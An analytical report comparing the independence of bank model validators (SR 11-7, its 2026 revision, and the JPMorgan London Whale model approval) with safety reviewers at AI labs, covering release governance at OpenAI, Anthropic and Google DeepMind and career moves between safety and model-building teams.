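# Career movement and shared culture between safety reviewers and model builders at AI labs

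## Effective challenge in banks and safety review at AI labs

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Before a lab releases a new model, some of its employees assess whether the model is safe enough. They test, for example, whether it could break into computer systems on its own or help a novice make a pathogen. Reviewers need to understand how such models work, and few people do, so labs hire them from the same small pool as the builders, the staff who train and improve the models (also called the capabilities team). People also move between the two kinds of work. This raises the question of whether a reviewer who may later join the builders, or who depends on them, can challenge them credibly.

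Auditors and bank supervisors faced this problem long before AI labs did, and the ways such checks can fail have standard names. A revolving door is the movement of staff between a body that checks and the body it checks. Cognitive capture, also called cultural capture, happens when a checker adopts the assumptions of the party it checks through contact, status or shared identity rather than bribery. Self-review means assessing work that one did, designed or managed oneself. None of these requires bad faith. The same closeness also helps, because a reviewer who has built models knows where the faults tend to be.

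### What a bank's model validators do

Of the precedents with a written standard, banking is the closest to safety review at AI labs. In a bank, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the capital the bank should hold against losses. A validator is a bank employee who checks models that others built. Supervisors use the term "model risk" for the danger that a bank will rely on a flawed model or use a sound one for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

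*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, divides the validator's work into three parts. First, the validator examines the model's design by reviewing its theory, data and assumptions, comparing them with alternatives, and testing extreme inputs to find where the model becomes unstable. Second, the validator monitors the model in use by comparing its output with that of other models and reviewing cases in which staff overrode it, because frequent overrides suggest that the model needs rebuilding. Third, the validator compares forecasts with what actually happened, which bankers call back-testing when the data come from a period that the developers did not use.

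A back-test can give a validator concrete evidence about a model. Suppose a trading desk's model predicts that the desk will lose more than $10 million on only one day in a hundred. Over 250 trading days, that should happen two or three times. If it happens twelve times, the validator has good reason to send the model back. If it happens three times, all in the same week, the model also deserves a look, because the total is about right but the model may be failing just when markets turn rough.

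### Incentives, competence and influence

The 2011 guidance was the American standard for fifteen years. Bankers mostly call it SR 11-7, after the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011); the OCC's number for it is 2011-12. Its central idea is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by informed, objective people who can find a model's faults and get them corrected. Because the definition includes correction, a validator who writes a strong critique that nobody acts on has not provided effective challenge.

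The two agencies held that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Competence means technical skill and some familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature inside the bank and the backing of senior managers. Validators should be able to confront developers and escalate their findings, and the person they report to should have enough influence to make sure problems are fixed. To tell whether a bank's validators have influence, the agencies proposed looking for a pattern of cases in which validation changed a model or its use.

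The regulators wrote most about incentives. They thought validators were more likely to press a point when the bank separates them from model development and when its pay practices and culture reward criticism. How banks actually paid and ranked validators is a separate question. Validators should generally be people who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes.

However, the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that "independence is not an end in itself" and told banks to judge it by actions and outcomes. Separate reporting lines may support independence but don't prove it. The regulators accepted that developers and users are sometimes the best people to do a piece of validation work, provided that an independent person then reviews it critically and carries out further checks. In their view, developers are an important source of information, but validators should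 never treat them as an objective source or as the only one.

Neither agency wrote anything about validators' next jobs. Read strictly, the rule against a stake in the verdict covers a validator who expects to apply to the modelling desk next year and doesn't want to embarrass its head. But that stake is weaker than a bonus that depends on the model's approval. It is also much harder to detect, because validators' career hopes, unlike reporting lines, are hard for a bank to list.

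The agencies wrote more plainly about model users, whom they expected to question only the results that hurt them. They also warned that users may take a run of favourable outcomes as a sign that the model carries little risk. For the same reason, they valued validation most in calm periods, when risk estimates tend to become more optimistic. A reviewer whose employer profits from each release is open to a similar bias, even without personal ambitions.

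Two further provisions strengthened the 2011 standard. First, if validation found significant deficiencies in a model, the bank was not to use it, or was to use it only under very tight constraints, until it had dealt with them. The bank's risk-control staff were to have the authority to restrict a model's use. Second, internal audit, the department that checks a bank's own controls, was to evaluate the validators' objectivity, competence and standing, and whether they had the right incentives to discover and report faults. Auditors who had done validation work were not to take part in this assessment, so that they would not review their own work.

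Hiring validators for competence can weaken their incentive to challenge models. The surest way to find someone who can analyze a model critically is to hire a person who has built one, but that person has friends among the builders, shares their training and could plausibly go back. A bank that recruits only people with no such ties avoids the incentive problem, but the developers may well be able to talk its validators out of their objections. The agencies left each bank to decide how to balance competence and incentives, and to show by results that it had done so.

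### The revision of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still includes effective challenge, with slightly reworded conditions: the expertise to conduct a critical challenge, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing and influence to bring about change. The agencies expect the text to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

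They removed the 2011 passages on compensation and on a culture that encourages questioning. They also removed the call, in the section on validation, for people without a stake in the verdict, and replaced it with a statement that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. The only remaining mention of incentives is a brief remark, in a passage on roles and responsibilities, that conflicts of interest can arise when development and validation groups answer to different reporting lines with misaligned incentives.

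One can read this as an extension of the 2011 position. If actions and outcomes were always the test, an organisation chart was only a proxy for them, and a bank with timid validators deserved no credit for a tidy chart. But the revision also drops criteria that a supervisor can check before anything has gone wrong, such as bonus plans and reporting lines. Rigour is harder to check, because judging it requires the ability to redo at least part of the review, and the original problem was a shortage of people who can do that. The agencies attributed the revision to supervisory experience, feedback from industry and advances in modelling. They cited no finding that pay and culture don't matter, so the deletion is poor evidence that they don't.

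The new text also has less legal force. The Federal Reserve and its partners wrote that it contains no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, on the ground that such systems are novel and changing fast. Older kinds of machine learning are still covered. A bank that runs a chatbot on a lab's model therefore cannot look to SR 26-2 for guidance on that model, and the lab, which is not a bank, was never subject to it.

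Bank guidance is a useful analogy for AI labs because the agencies identified the separate elements of a credible check and banks have had years to try them. The analogy is loose in at least one important respect. Market results test a trading model every day, whereas a lab's claim that its model will not help anyone build a weapon may go untested until it fails, and a single failure could do great harm. Judging reviewers' independence by outcomes works best when outcomes are frequent, so an outsider assessing such a claim has to rely instead on the conditions under which the reviewers work and the record of what they managed to change.

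### Who reviews and who decides at the labs

Where labs state those conditions publicly, they do so in documents they call frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies published one after a summit of governments and AI firms in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores all twelve on 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and treats risk governance as one of four areas. Legislators increasingly rely on the frameworks to hold the companies to account, so the wording on who may decide what has some importance.

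OpenAI has described its arrangements in the most detail. The main body is the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) described as a cross-functional group that evaluates risk levels and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff first run automated tests on each new frontier model to see whether it is nearing a dangerous level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. They put the results into a Capabilities Report, which the group uses to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it, or needs deeper study, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a Safeguards Report, which sets out how someone could cause severe harm with the model, what OpenAI has done to prevent it and how much risk remains. The group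 can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, for one-year terms that it may renew. Leadership can decide without the group, which the framework says has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions, and according to OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

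Measured against the 2011 bank standard, the group has a fair claim to competence but much less formal influence. The bank agencies wanted control staff who could restrict a model themselves, whereas OpenAI's reviewers advise an executive who can overrule them and who decides whether they serve another year. The reviewers could still have informal influence, since a chief executive may find it awkward to override a written objection, and OpenAI lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation. The governance appendix contains almost nothing on incentives. It has no rule on members' pay or later jobs, and none that keeps members from judging models they helped train.

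OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, refers readers to the appendix just described for decisions about deployment. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior people in existing teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson denied that the team had been disbanded and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both accounts have specialists in charge of each risk, but they differ on whether those specialists still form one team. The reporting line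 matters more for reviewers' independence, and on OpenAI's account it runs to a safety executive rather than to the people who train the models.

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework after a model called Astra came close to the highest risk level for cybersecurity. By November the company was requiring a safety review before a model could advance from research to use by employees, and again before release to outsiders. But in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes the advisory group's role more loosely, saying the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with it. This could mean the group has a smaller role than before, but it could also reflect the wider reach of the new reviews, which cover stages of development that the older procedure often did not.

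Anthropic relies more on written reports and on people outside the chain of command. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it publishes Risk Reports, with some redactions, and aims to have credible independent parties review them. The company describes its governance commitments as similar to those in its previous policy. An earlier edition of the policy, from 2025, provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying it out, and a channel for staff to report breaches. Under that edition, the officer and the chief executive together had the final say on whether a model met the policy's standards. If that arrangement still applies, senior executives make the final decision at Anthropic, as they do at OpenAI.

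The difference lies in who else has a say. At Anthropic, that includes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose some of its directors. Since 29 April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of changes, the trust has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of external reviewers, and has received regular briefings. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes two special cases. Both the board and the trust must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to existing risk. An independent third party must review the report if the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and the company has redacted the report significantly.

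Of the bodies described here, the trust comes closest to meeting the old bank rule against having a stake in the verdict. Its weakness is competence, because trustees have to rely on staff or outside experts to tell them what a technical report leaves out, and those experts mostly come from the same small pool. Approving the choice of reviewers at least lets trustees ask where a proposed reviewer has worked or hopes to work.

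Google DeepMind has spread the task over several committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, corporate governance bodies approve the response plan when a model nears a dangerous capability. The examples given are DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The company has since revised the framework, so the names may have changed. Such councils can include people from outside the research group, but the public can't tell from the councils' names whether they do.

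### Judging a release and making the model safe

"Safety" at a lab covers two jobs. Some staff measure what a model can do and judge whether the case for releasing it is sound. Others do alignment work, which is research and training aimed at making a model behave as its developers intend. Only the people who judge the case for release are reviewers in the sense used in effective challenge. Alignment researchers may be just as worried about AI and may work in the same department, but their methods can become part of the product.

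OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests, removing hazardous knowledge from it and teaching it to follow instructions reliably. Suppose a researcher devises a method that makes a model refuse questions about dangerous pathogens. The builders use it to train the next model, and the Safeguards Report then cites it as a reason why release is acceptable. If the same researcher helps to judge that report, she is reviewing her own work, even though her job title includes "safety" and she has never tried to make a model more capable. Work on reliable instruction-following is even harder to separate from model building, because customers want it whether or not it prevents harm.

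In bank terms she is a developer. Under the 2011 standard, validators would have listened to her closely, but someone other than her would have tested the method. The distinction also affects how to interpret news of job changes. An alignment researcher who joins the team that trains the flagship model may keep doing much the same work under a different manager. A release reviewer who makes the same move will submit work to former colleagues, and may have known about the move while still reviewing that team's work.

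## How people move between safety and capabilities teams

People can move easily in either direction because the two teams need much the same skills. To find out whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, a reviewer has to write a set of test tasks, connect the model to software it can operate, perhaps train a copy further on biology to see its full ability, and work out whether a change in the score is meaningful. Asking the model isn't enough, because it may refuse, or answer badly without the right tools. A builder who wants the next model to write better code goes through the same steps with different tasks. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, OpenAI once promised to run safety tests on copies of its models that it had trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. To run such tests, a safety team needs people who know how to train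 models.

Programmes that prepare people for safety research select for these skills. MATS, one such fellowship, places about 120 junior researchers with about 100 mentors in each cohort. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS scored applicants for experimental work on research skills (50%), technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). Machine-learning and software engineering made up four-fifths of the technical execution mark, so engineering counted for 28% of the total. A lab hiring model builders would want many of the same skills. But the overlap isn't complete, because MATS cut the research mark by up to 40% when an applicant's experience was far from the mentors' topics.

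Anthropic's fellowship now has separate tracks for AI safety, AI security, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and the performance of machine-learning systems, according to a September notice from USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school in Los Angeles. The last two sound much closer to model building. The programme's main technical requirement is strong Python programming.

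### Where safety trainees go

MATS advertises that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded safety start-ups that are still active. Apollo Research, which tests other companies' models, is one of these start-ups. The 80% includes people both inside and outside labs, so it doesn't show how many became colleagues of model builders.

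A MATS survey of its alumni from the third quarter of 2025 is fair evidence that many trainees end up at labs, but it doesn't reliably measure how many. MATS received 123 replies and analysed 106 of them by cohort. Pooling the nine cohorts gives about 81% at a "frontier lab" and about 95% at an "AI safety org", so at least three-quarters of the respondents must fall into both categories. MATS doesn't define either one. Its commentary also puts the share at safety organisations at 50–80% or more, although the lowest figure for any cohort in its table is 83%. Alumni chose whether to reply, and MATS warns that the successful and engaged ones did so more often.

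When asked what MATS had done for them, 32 respondents named better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as from outside evaluators, so a reference from a lab employee can start a safety researcher's career.

Anthropic's fellowship is a shorter route into the company. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, each working with Anthropic mentors for four months. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts then joined full-time to work on safety. According to an Anthropic recruitment notice, over 40% received an offer. One fellow devised a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, and the company made the method a key part of its protections for released models. None of these figures measures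 how many people start on a lab's safety team and later move to training models.

### Counts of moves between labs

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the largest count, by the British data company Zeki Data. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 60% joined one of three direct rivals (25% Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI).

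Zeki also estimated that research and engineering staff grew by 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, compared with 27% at Google DeepMind. At Anthropic's rate, about three-fifths of the people in these jobs have joined within the past year. But Zeki did not separate safety staff from builders, which would have been hard because both groups share one of the job titles it tracked, "member of technical staff".

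Older figures show a similar pattern. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the figure was almost eleven times. This analysis doesn't count safety staff separately either.

Moves inside a lab are harder to count. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, ranked internal transfer as Google DeepMind's most common source of recruits but gave no breakdown by team. Outsiders could trace one DeepMind group because its members had signed a paper. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had 29 authors, and Nolan reports that 13 have left. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors within a year, some of them to its Gemini models. Anyone could trace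 a safety team the same way, using the names on its papers.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) provides the closest thing to a count of safety staff movement. It reports an estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of future, more powerful systems and about 16 remained by August. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company and relied on memory and contacts, but the article names eight of the people who left, in addition to the two heads of their team, and OpenAI did not give a different figure in its reply. The estimate covers people who left the company, so it doesn't show how many changed teams.

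### From safety work to other work in the same lab

Press reports cover almost only managers and executives, whom Zeki's count leaves out. They also concentrate on OpenAI, perhaps because it reorganises more often or because reporters watch it more closely. Ordinary researchers who change teams rarely make the news, so the named cases below can show that a route exists but not how many people take it.

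The clearest examples come from OpenAI's Preparedness team. In July 2024 the company removed Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, as the team's head and assigned him to work on AI reasoning. Fortune (2025) described safety as a related part of the new job, so even this move didn't take him entirely out of safety work. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

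His move does not show that his earlier judgements were biased. The company reassigned him, and he may not have sought the job or known about it while he was reviewing models. Showing bias would require his verdicts, the date he learned of the move, and some sign that he became more lenient after that. The effect on his successor is easier to see, because the Preparedness team now had to assess models from a company where its former head worked on reasoning research.

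That successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also left the role by April 2025. He announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI and was writing code again after eleven years. His new job was product work, which is not closely related to training frontier models. A spokesperson told Obsolete that he had helped prepare the new version of the Preparedness Framework and would probably stay involved in some capacity.

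Dylan Scandinaro took the post in February 2026 and held it for about five months. The Next Web reported that he now works on the implications of self-improving AI. That is one of the risks OpenAI tests for, so he may still be doing a reviewer's work with a narrower scope. All three men took other jobs inside OpenAI when they gave up the post.

Whole teams have also dispersed. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more intelligent than people. Kokotajlo said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. That October, Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, resigned, and other departments absorbed his team. In early 2026, OpenAI transferred the seven employees of its mission alignment team elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.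 The team had promoted OpenAI's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, which is different from judging releases. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August. Where the others went matters more here, but it is unclear from Platformer's account.

### From model building to safety

Press coverage of individual builders who become reviewers is hard to find, perhaps only because such moves aren't newsworthy. The best-documented change in this direction concerns managers. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese and expanded her title to vice-president of research and safety. It was the second time in under two years that the company had placed safety under a research lead.

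This complicates OpenAI's statement in August that its specialists in each catastrophic risk report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. If the July arrangement still holds, Jain's own reporting line leads to an executive who is also responsible for research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the merger in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He wanted safety work to influence decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly. In the terms of the old bank standard, he was offering the reviewers more influence but somewhat less separation from the builders.

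Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, became head of safety systems in 2024, and left at the time of the merger. Stan lists both alignment and the Preparedness evaluations among his responsibilities, so one job already combined the two kinds of safety work. Someone in that position can end up overseeing a review of work he has managed without changing jobs.

### From one lab's safety team to another lab

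Safety staff who leave a lab often go to a competitor. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and went to Anthropic. John Schulman, another co-founder and OpenAI's alignment lead, joined Anthropic that August and left in February 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, left OpenAI in November 2024 and joined the same start-up. Obsolete records where Schulman and Weng went but not what they were hired to do, so either may have moved from safety to model building.

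In January 2026 Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team after three years at OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* credits her with founding OpenAI's model policy research team and leading work on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental distress. She had also contributed to GPT-4 and GPT-5, so she had worked on both the products and the rules for them.

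Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction, from a safety team at Anthropic to running Preparedness at OpenAI, a job advertised with base pay of up to $555,000 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Of these moves to rival labs, his most clearly led to a reviewer's job. It also shows that a reviewer's next job need not be with the model builders at his own lab, which affects how much he risks by annoying them.

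### Between labs and outside evaluators

Government institutes that test AI models hire from the same pool. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that the American and British institutes had recruited Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two of the field's most influential researchers. People also join these institutes from the training programmes. Joseph Bloom, whose endorsement appears in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

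People also join labs from organisations that fund or study safety from outside. Joe Carlsmith had worked full-time since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team studying the potential impact of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that his new job was to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, which is alignment work that goes directly into the product. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, which may have influenced what he wrote.

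While at OpenAI, Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method chatbots now depend on, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He later joined the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*, OpenAI chose him for its foundation's board and for the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. He joins the committee with a builder's knowledge of how the models work, having helped invent a method used to train them.

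## What bank validators' careers show about independence

Banks, like AI labs, recruit model checkers and model builders from the same pool of graduates. Both jobs go to quants (quantitative analysts), who design mathematical models to price financial contracts, measure risk or predict markets. Joshi's *On Becoming a Quant* treats desk quants and model validation quants as two branches of one profession. Desk quants write the pricing models that traders use, and validation quants independently write those models again to check that the traders' versions are correct. Someone trained for one job could plausibly do the other. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the people who design risk models for large banks usually have doctorates in mathematics, finance or physics.

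### Pay, status and ways out

Joshi himself worked at RBS, a British bank, from 1999 to 2005, first as a quant analyst and then as head of quantitative research within the risk department, according to Next Finance's *Mark Joshi: «senior management have to be more mathematically sophisticated»*. His guide says that a desk quant works close to where the money is made and has opportunities to move into trading, but the job is more stressful and, at some firms, involves little research. The advantage of validation, he says, is that it is more relaxed. He told Next Finance that people work in banks for the money. If he was right, few of the best candidates will choose validation because it is calmer.

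Two articles on eFinancialCareers, a jobs website, describe validation more harshly. In *Morgan Stanley man escapes 'model validation' for big job*, Butcher reports that banks hired many validators, often placing them in offshore locations such as Poland, after the financial crisis, when regulators began to require more checks on models. She calls the job "a bit of a career cul de sac". A senior quant told her that it paid poorly and made it hard to move to the front office, the part of a bank that trades and deals with clients.

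*What are validation jobs in banks?* was even gloomier. Its pseudonymous author, Gibbons, a quant with more than two decades in finance, wrote that the average bank quant now worked on validation for a new set of trading rules, and that the role was simply to put a "seal of approval" on the numbers. He expected banks to need fewer excellent quants and to leave the rest in low-end validation jobs that didn't really require a doctorate.

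This evidence on pay is weak because neither article gives a validator's salary, and each depends largely on one quant whom readers cannot identify. Gibbons was also complaining about the decline of quant work in general, including developers' work, so his account doesn't show that validators do worse than developers. The claim that validators find it hard to move to the trading side has slightly better support, because Joshi mentions moves into trading only when he describes the desk job.

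Some validators do reach senior jobs. David Bai, the man in Butcher's headline, had a Princeton doctorate and started as a quant at Salomon Brothers in 1996. He went into market risk at Bear Stearns, rose to head of interest-rate model review at BNP Paribas, and from 2010 ran a series of model review teams at Morgan Stanley. He then became head of the whole risk department at CICC, a Chinese bank, in Hong Kong. He left validation for a more senior checking job, so he didn't need a trading desk to hire him. But Butcher presents him as an exception, and he had to leave both New York and London to get that job.

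Former front-office staff also move into risk jobs. In *Risk recruitment shifts to former front-office execs*, a City of London recruiter describes former executives at British firms taking jobs in credit and market risk as banks and regulators expanded their risk departments after the crisis. The same reasoning applies to these jobs, although they were not in validation. An executive who has finished with trading probably has less to gain from pleasing traders than a young quant who hopes to become one, and already knows how a trading desk works.

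### Closing the route to the trading desk

Suppose a validator could earn an extra $100,000 a year by moving to the trading desk. She thinks she has a 30% chance of getting the job, and that a fight with the head of the desk over his model would reduce it to 10%. The fight would therefore lower her expected pay by $20,000 a year. If the bank never lets validators move to trading, a fight wouldn't affect her expected pay in this way, and she can object more freely. However, the bank then has to fill her post with someone willing to give up the extra $100,000 for good. Many of the best candidates will become developers instead, and the developers may end up understanding the models better than the validators do.

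A closed career route also gives independence only limited protection. A validator with nowhere else to go still depends on her manager for pay and promotion. She may also have less influence in a dispute with a trader, who has little reason to give way if he regards validation as a formality. A dead-end job may improve a validator's incentives but make it harder for the bank to get the competence and influence that effective challenge also requires.

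Much of the trouble in this example comes from the difference in pay. If the bank raises validators' pay until the desk job pays only $25,000 more, the same fight costs her $5,000, and the bank can recruit better people for validation. Higher pay would not solve the whole problem, because Butcher thinks most quants would rather support traders directly than check that models work. Still, it helps with both sides of the dilemma, whereas closing the route helps with one and makes the other worse.

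AI labs could not easily stop safety reviewers from moving to model-building teams, because a reviewer barred from one lab's teams could apply to a rival's.

### What regulators asked of banks

In 2010, the Federal Reserve and three other American regulators issued *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies*, which asked banks to pay risk and control staff enough to attract and keep people with suitable expertise. The regulators also wanted bonuses for these employees not to depend substantially on the financial results of the units they review. Banks were to judge them mainly on whether they met the objectives of their own function, such as adherence to internal controls.

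The first request makes a checking job less of a sacrifice, and the second removes a direct reward for leniency. The word "substantially" still allows a validator's bonus to come partly from the profits of the unit she checks, or entirely from the profits of the whole bank. The regulators were less concerned about bank-wide bonuses, which they thought were too distant from most employees' own work to encourage imprudent risks.

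The agencies also warned that employees might try to influence the risk measures their pay depended on, which could spoil measures the bank used for other purposes. Separately, they wanted risk staff to help design risk-takers' pay, for example by approving the measures used to adjust it, because designing it well requires understanding those risks.

But the passage on control staff covers only pay in the current job. A bank could follow it exactly and still reward its most accommodating validator with a promotion to the trading desk.

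The rules for models that determine a bank's required capital gave banks much the same choice about separation as the 2011 guidance. A bank could keep validation independent of the model's development, implementation and operation, or have someone independent review whether the validation process was adequate and effective. The second option still required a bank that was short of experts to find another one.

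### Building a new risk model at JPMorgan

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. The losses became known as the "London Whale" affair because traders in London had built positions large enough to disturb the market. They worked for the Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. The Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses collected nearly 90,000 documents and conducted more than 25 interviews, so its report shows in unusual detail how reviewers came to approve a flawed model. Several former employees in London declined to speak to the subcommittee.

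The model estimated value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio is not expected to exceed over a fixed period at a stated level of confidence. JPMorgan's main version looked one day ahead at about 95% confidence, so the bank expected to lose more than the estimate on about five trading days in a hundred. The VaR limit was $95 million for the unit and $125 million for the whole bank.

Keith Stephan, a risk manager in the unit's London office, had designed the existing model. The unit chose Patrick Hagan, its senior quant, to design the replacement. Hagan worked with the traders, and his supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, ran the trading operation whose risk the model would measure. Hagan had a doctorate in applied mathematics from the California Institute of Technology and had been a scientist at Los Alamos, but he had never designed a VaR model. He built this one over about two months in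 late 2011 and told the subcommittee that he had felt rushed. JPMorgan said it was somewhat unusual for someone in a business unit to design the unit's own risk model but didn't break bank policy.

The traders had a reasonable technical complaint about the old measure. At 95% confidence, the bank's losses should have exceeded its VaR on 12 or 13 days a year, but Hagan said they had not done so once in the previous year. If each day's result were independent, the chance of that would be about three in a million. Bad days tend to cluster, so a year with no such losses is less surprising than this figure suggests. Still, the old measure may well have overstated the risk, and a good validator would have taken the complaint seriously.

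However, the unit also had a strong reason to want a lower figure, accurate or not. The bank had told it to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital a bank must hold. In December 2011 Martin-Artajo sent Ina Drew, who ran the unit, a plan to cut that total by $13 billion. He expected $7 billion of the cut to come from model changes, based on Hagan's estimates, and only $2 billion from shrinking the portfolio. The VaR model accounted for only about half a billion dollars.

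### How the Model Review Group approved it

On 16 January 2012, the unit's trades pushed it over its VaR limit and the whole bank over its own limit for four days. Irvin Goldman, the unit's new chief risk officer, told the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, that the traders were offsetting some of their positions. He wrote that the most important remedy was the new model, which he expected to cut the credit portfolio's VaR by 44%. Martin-Artajo forwarded this message to Hagan on 23 January and told him to "keep the pressure on our friends" in model validation and quantitative research. The same day, Hogan and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary VaR limit of $140 million for the bank until the end of the month.

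The Model Review Group was part of the bank's risk division, so its members did not work for the traders. They were less separate from model building, because another group in the same division normally developed or oversaw the bank's risk models. The reviewers identified mathematical and operational problems, noted that the unit calculated VaR by hand on error-prone spreadsheets, and asked the developers for plans to fix the problems, with dates. The developers set no dates and never completed the plans. Staff at the OCC, the bank's regulator, later judged that the unit should have finished this work before using the model.

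The group also skipped checks that might have exposed the fault. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months and examined any differences. This time the reviewers did only limited back-testing, because the unit lacked the data for more. According to the JPMorgan task force that investigated the losses, the reviewers never compared the two models' results. They approved the new model on 30 January.

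The unit's VaR for 27 January, the first day the new model covered, was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. Hagan told the subcommittee that the size of the drop surprised him, and that he didn't know exactly why his model gave lower results because he had never fully understood the old one. The subcommittee found no evidence that anyone in the Model Review Group questioned the difference at the time.

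Errors were part of the explanation. JPMorgan's task force later found calculation mistakes, including one that had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility, and a component that the group had never tested or approved. Hagan also ran the model himself. He had asked for an automated database but never received enough money for it, so he entered data into spreadsheets each trading day, often for hours.

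The bank made the problem worse by leaving the unit's VaR limit at $95 million, although someone had recommended lowering it to $70 million to match the new model. The traders could now take much more risk before reaching the limit. The net face value of their credit portfolio rose from about $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. On 6 April the new model put VaR at $68 million, while the old one would have put it at $192 million. The bank returned to the old model in May.

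A firmer review of the new model might have prevented much of the loss. An OCC specialist told the subcommittee that without the hurried approval, the traders would have had to reduce their risk. Dimon told Congress that the model had let them take more risk and had contributed to the loss. But the bank's most senior managers had already raised the risk limit after one breach, and they might have done so again.

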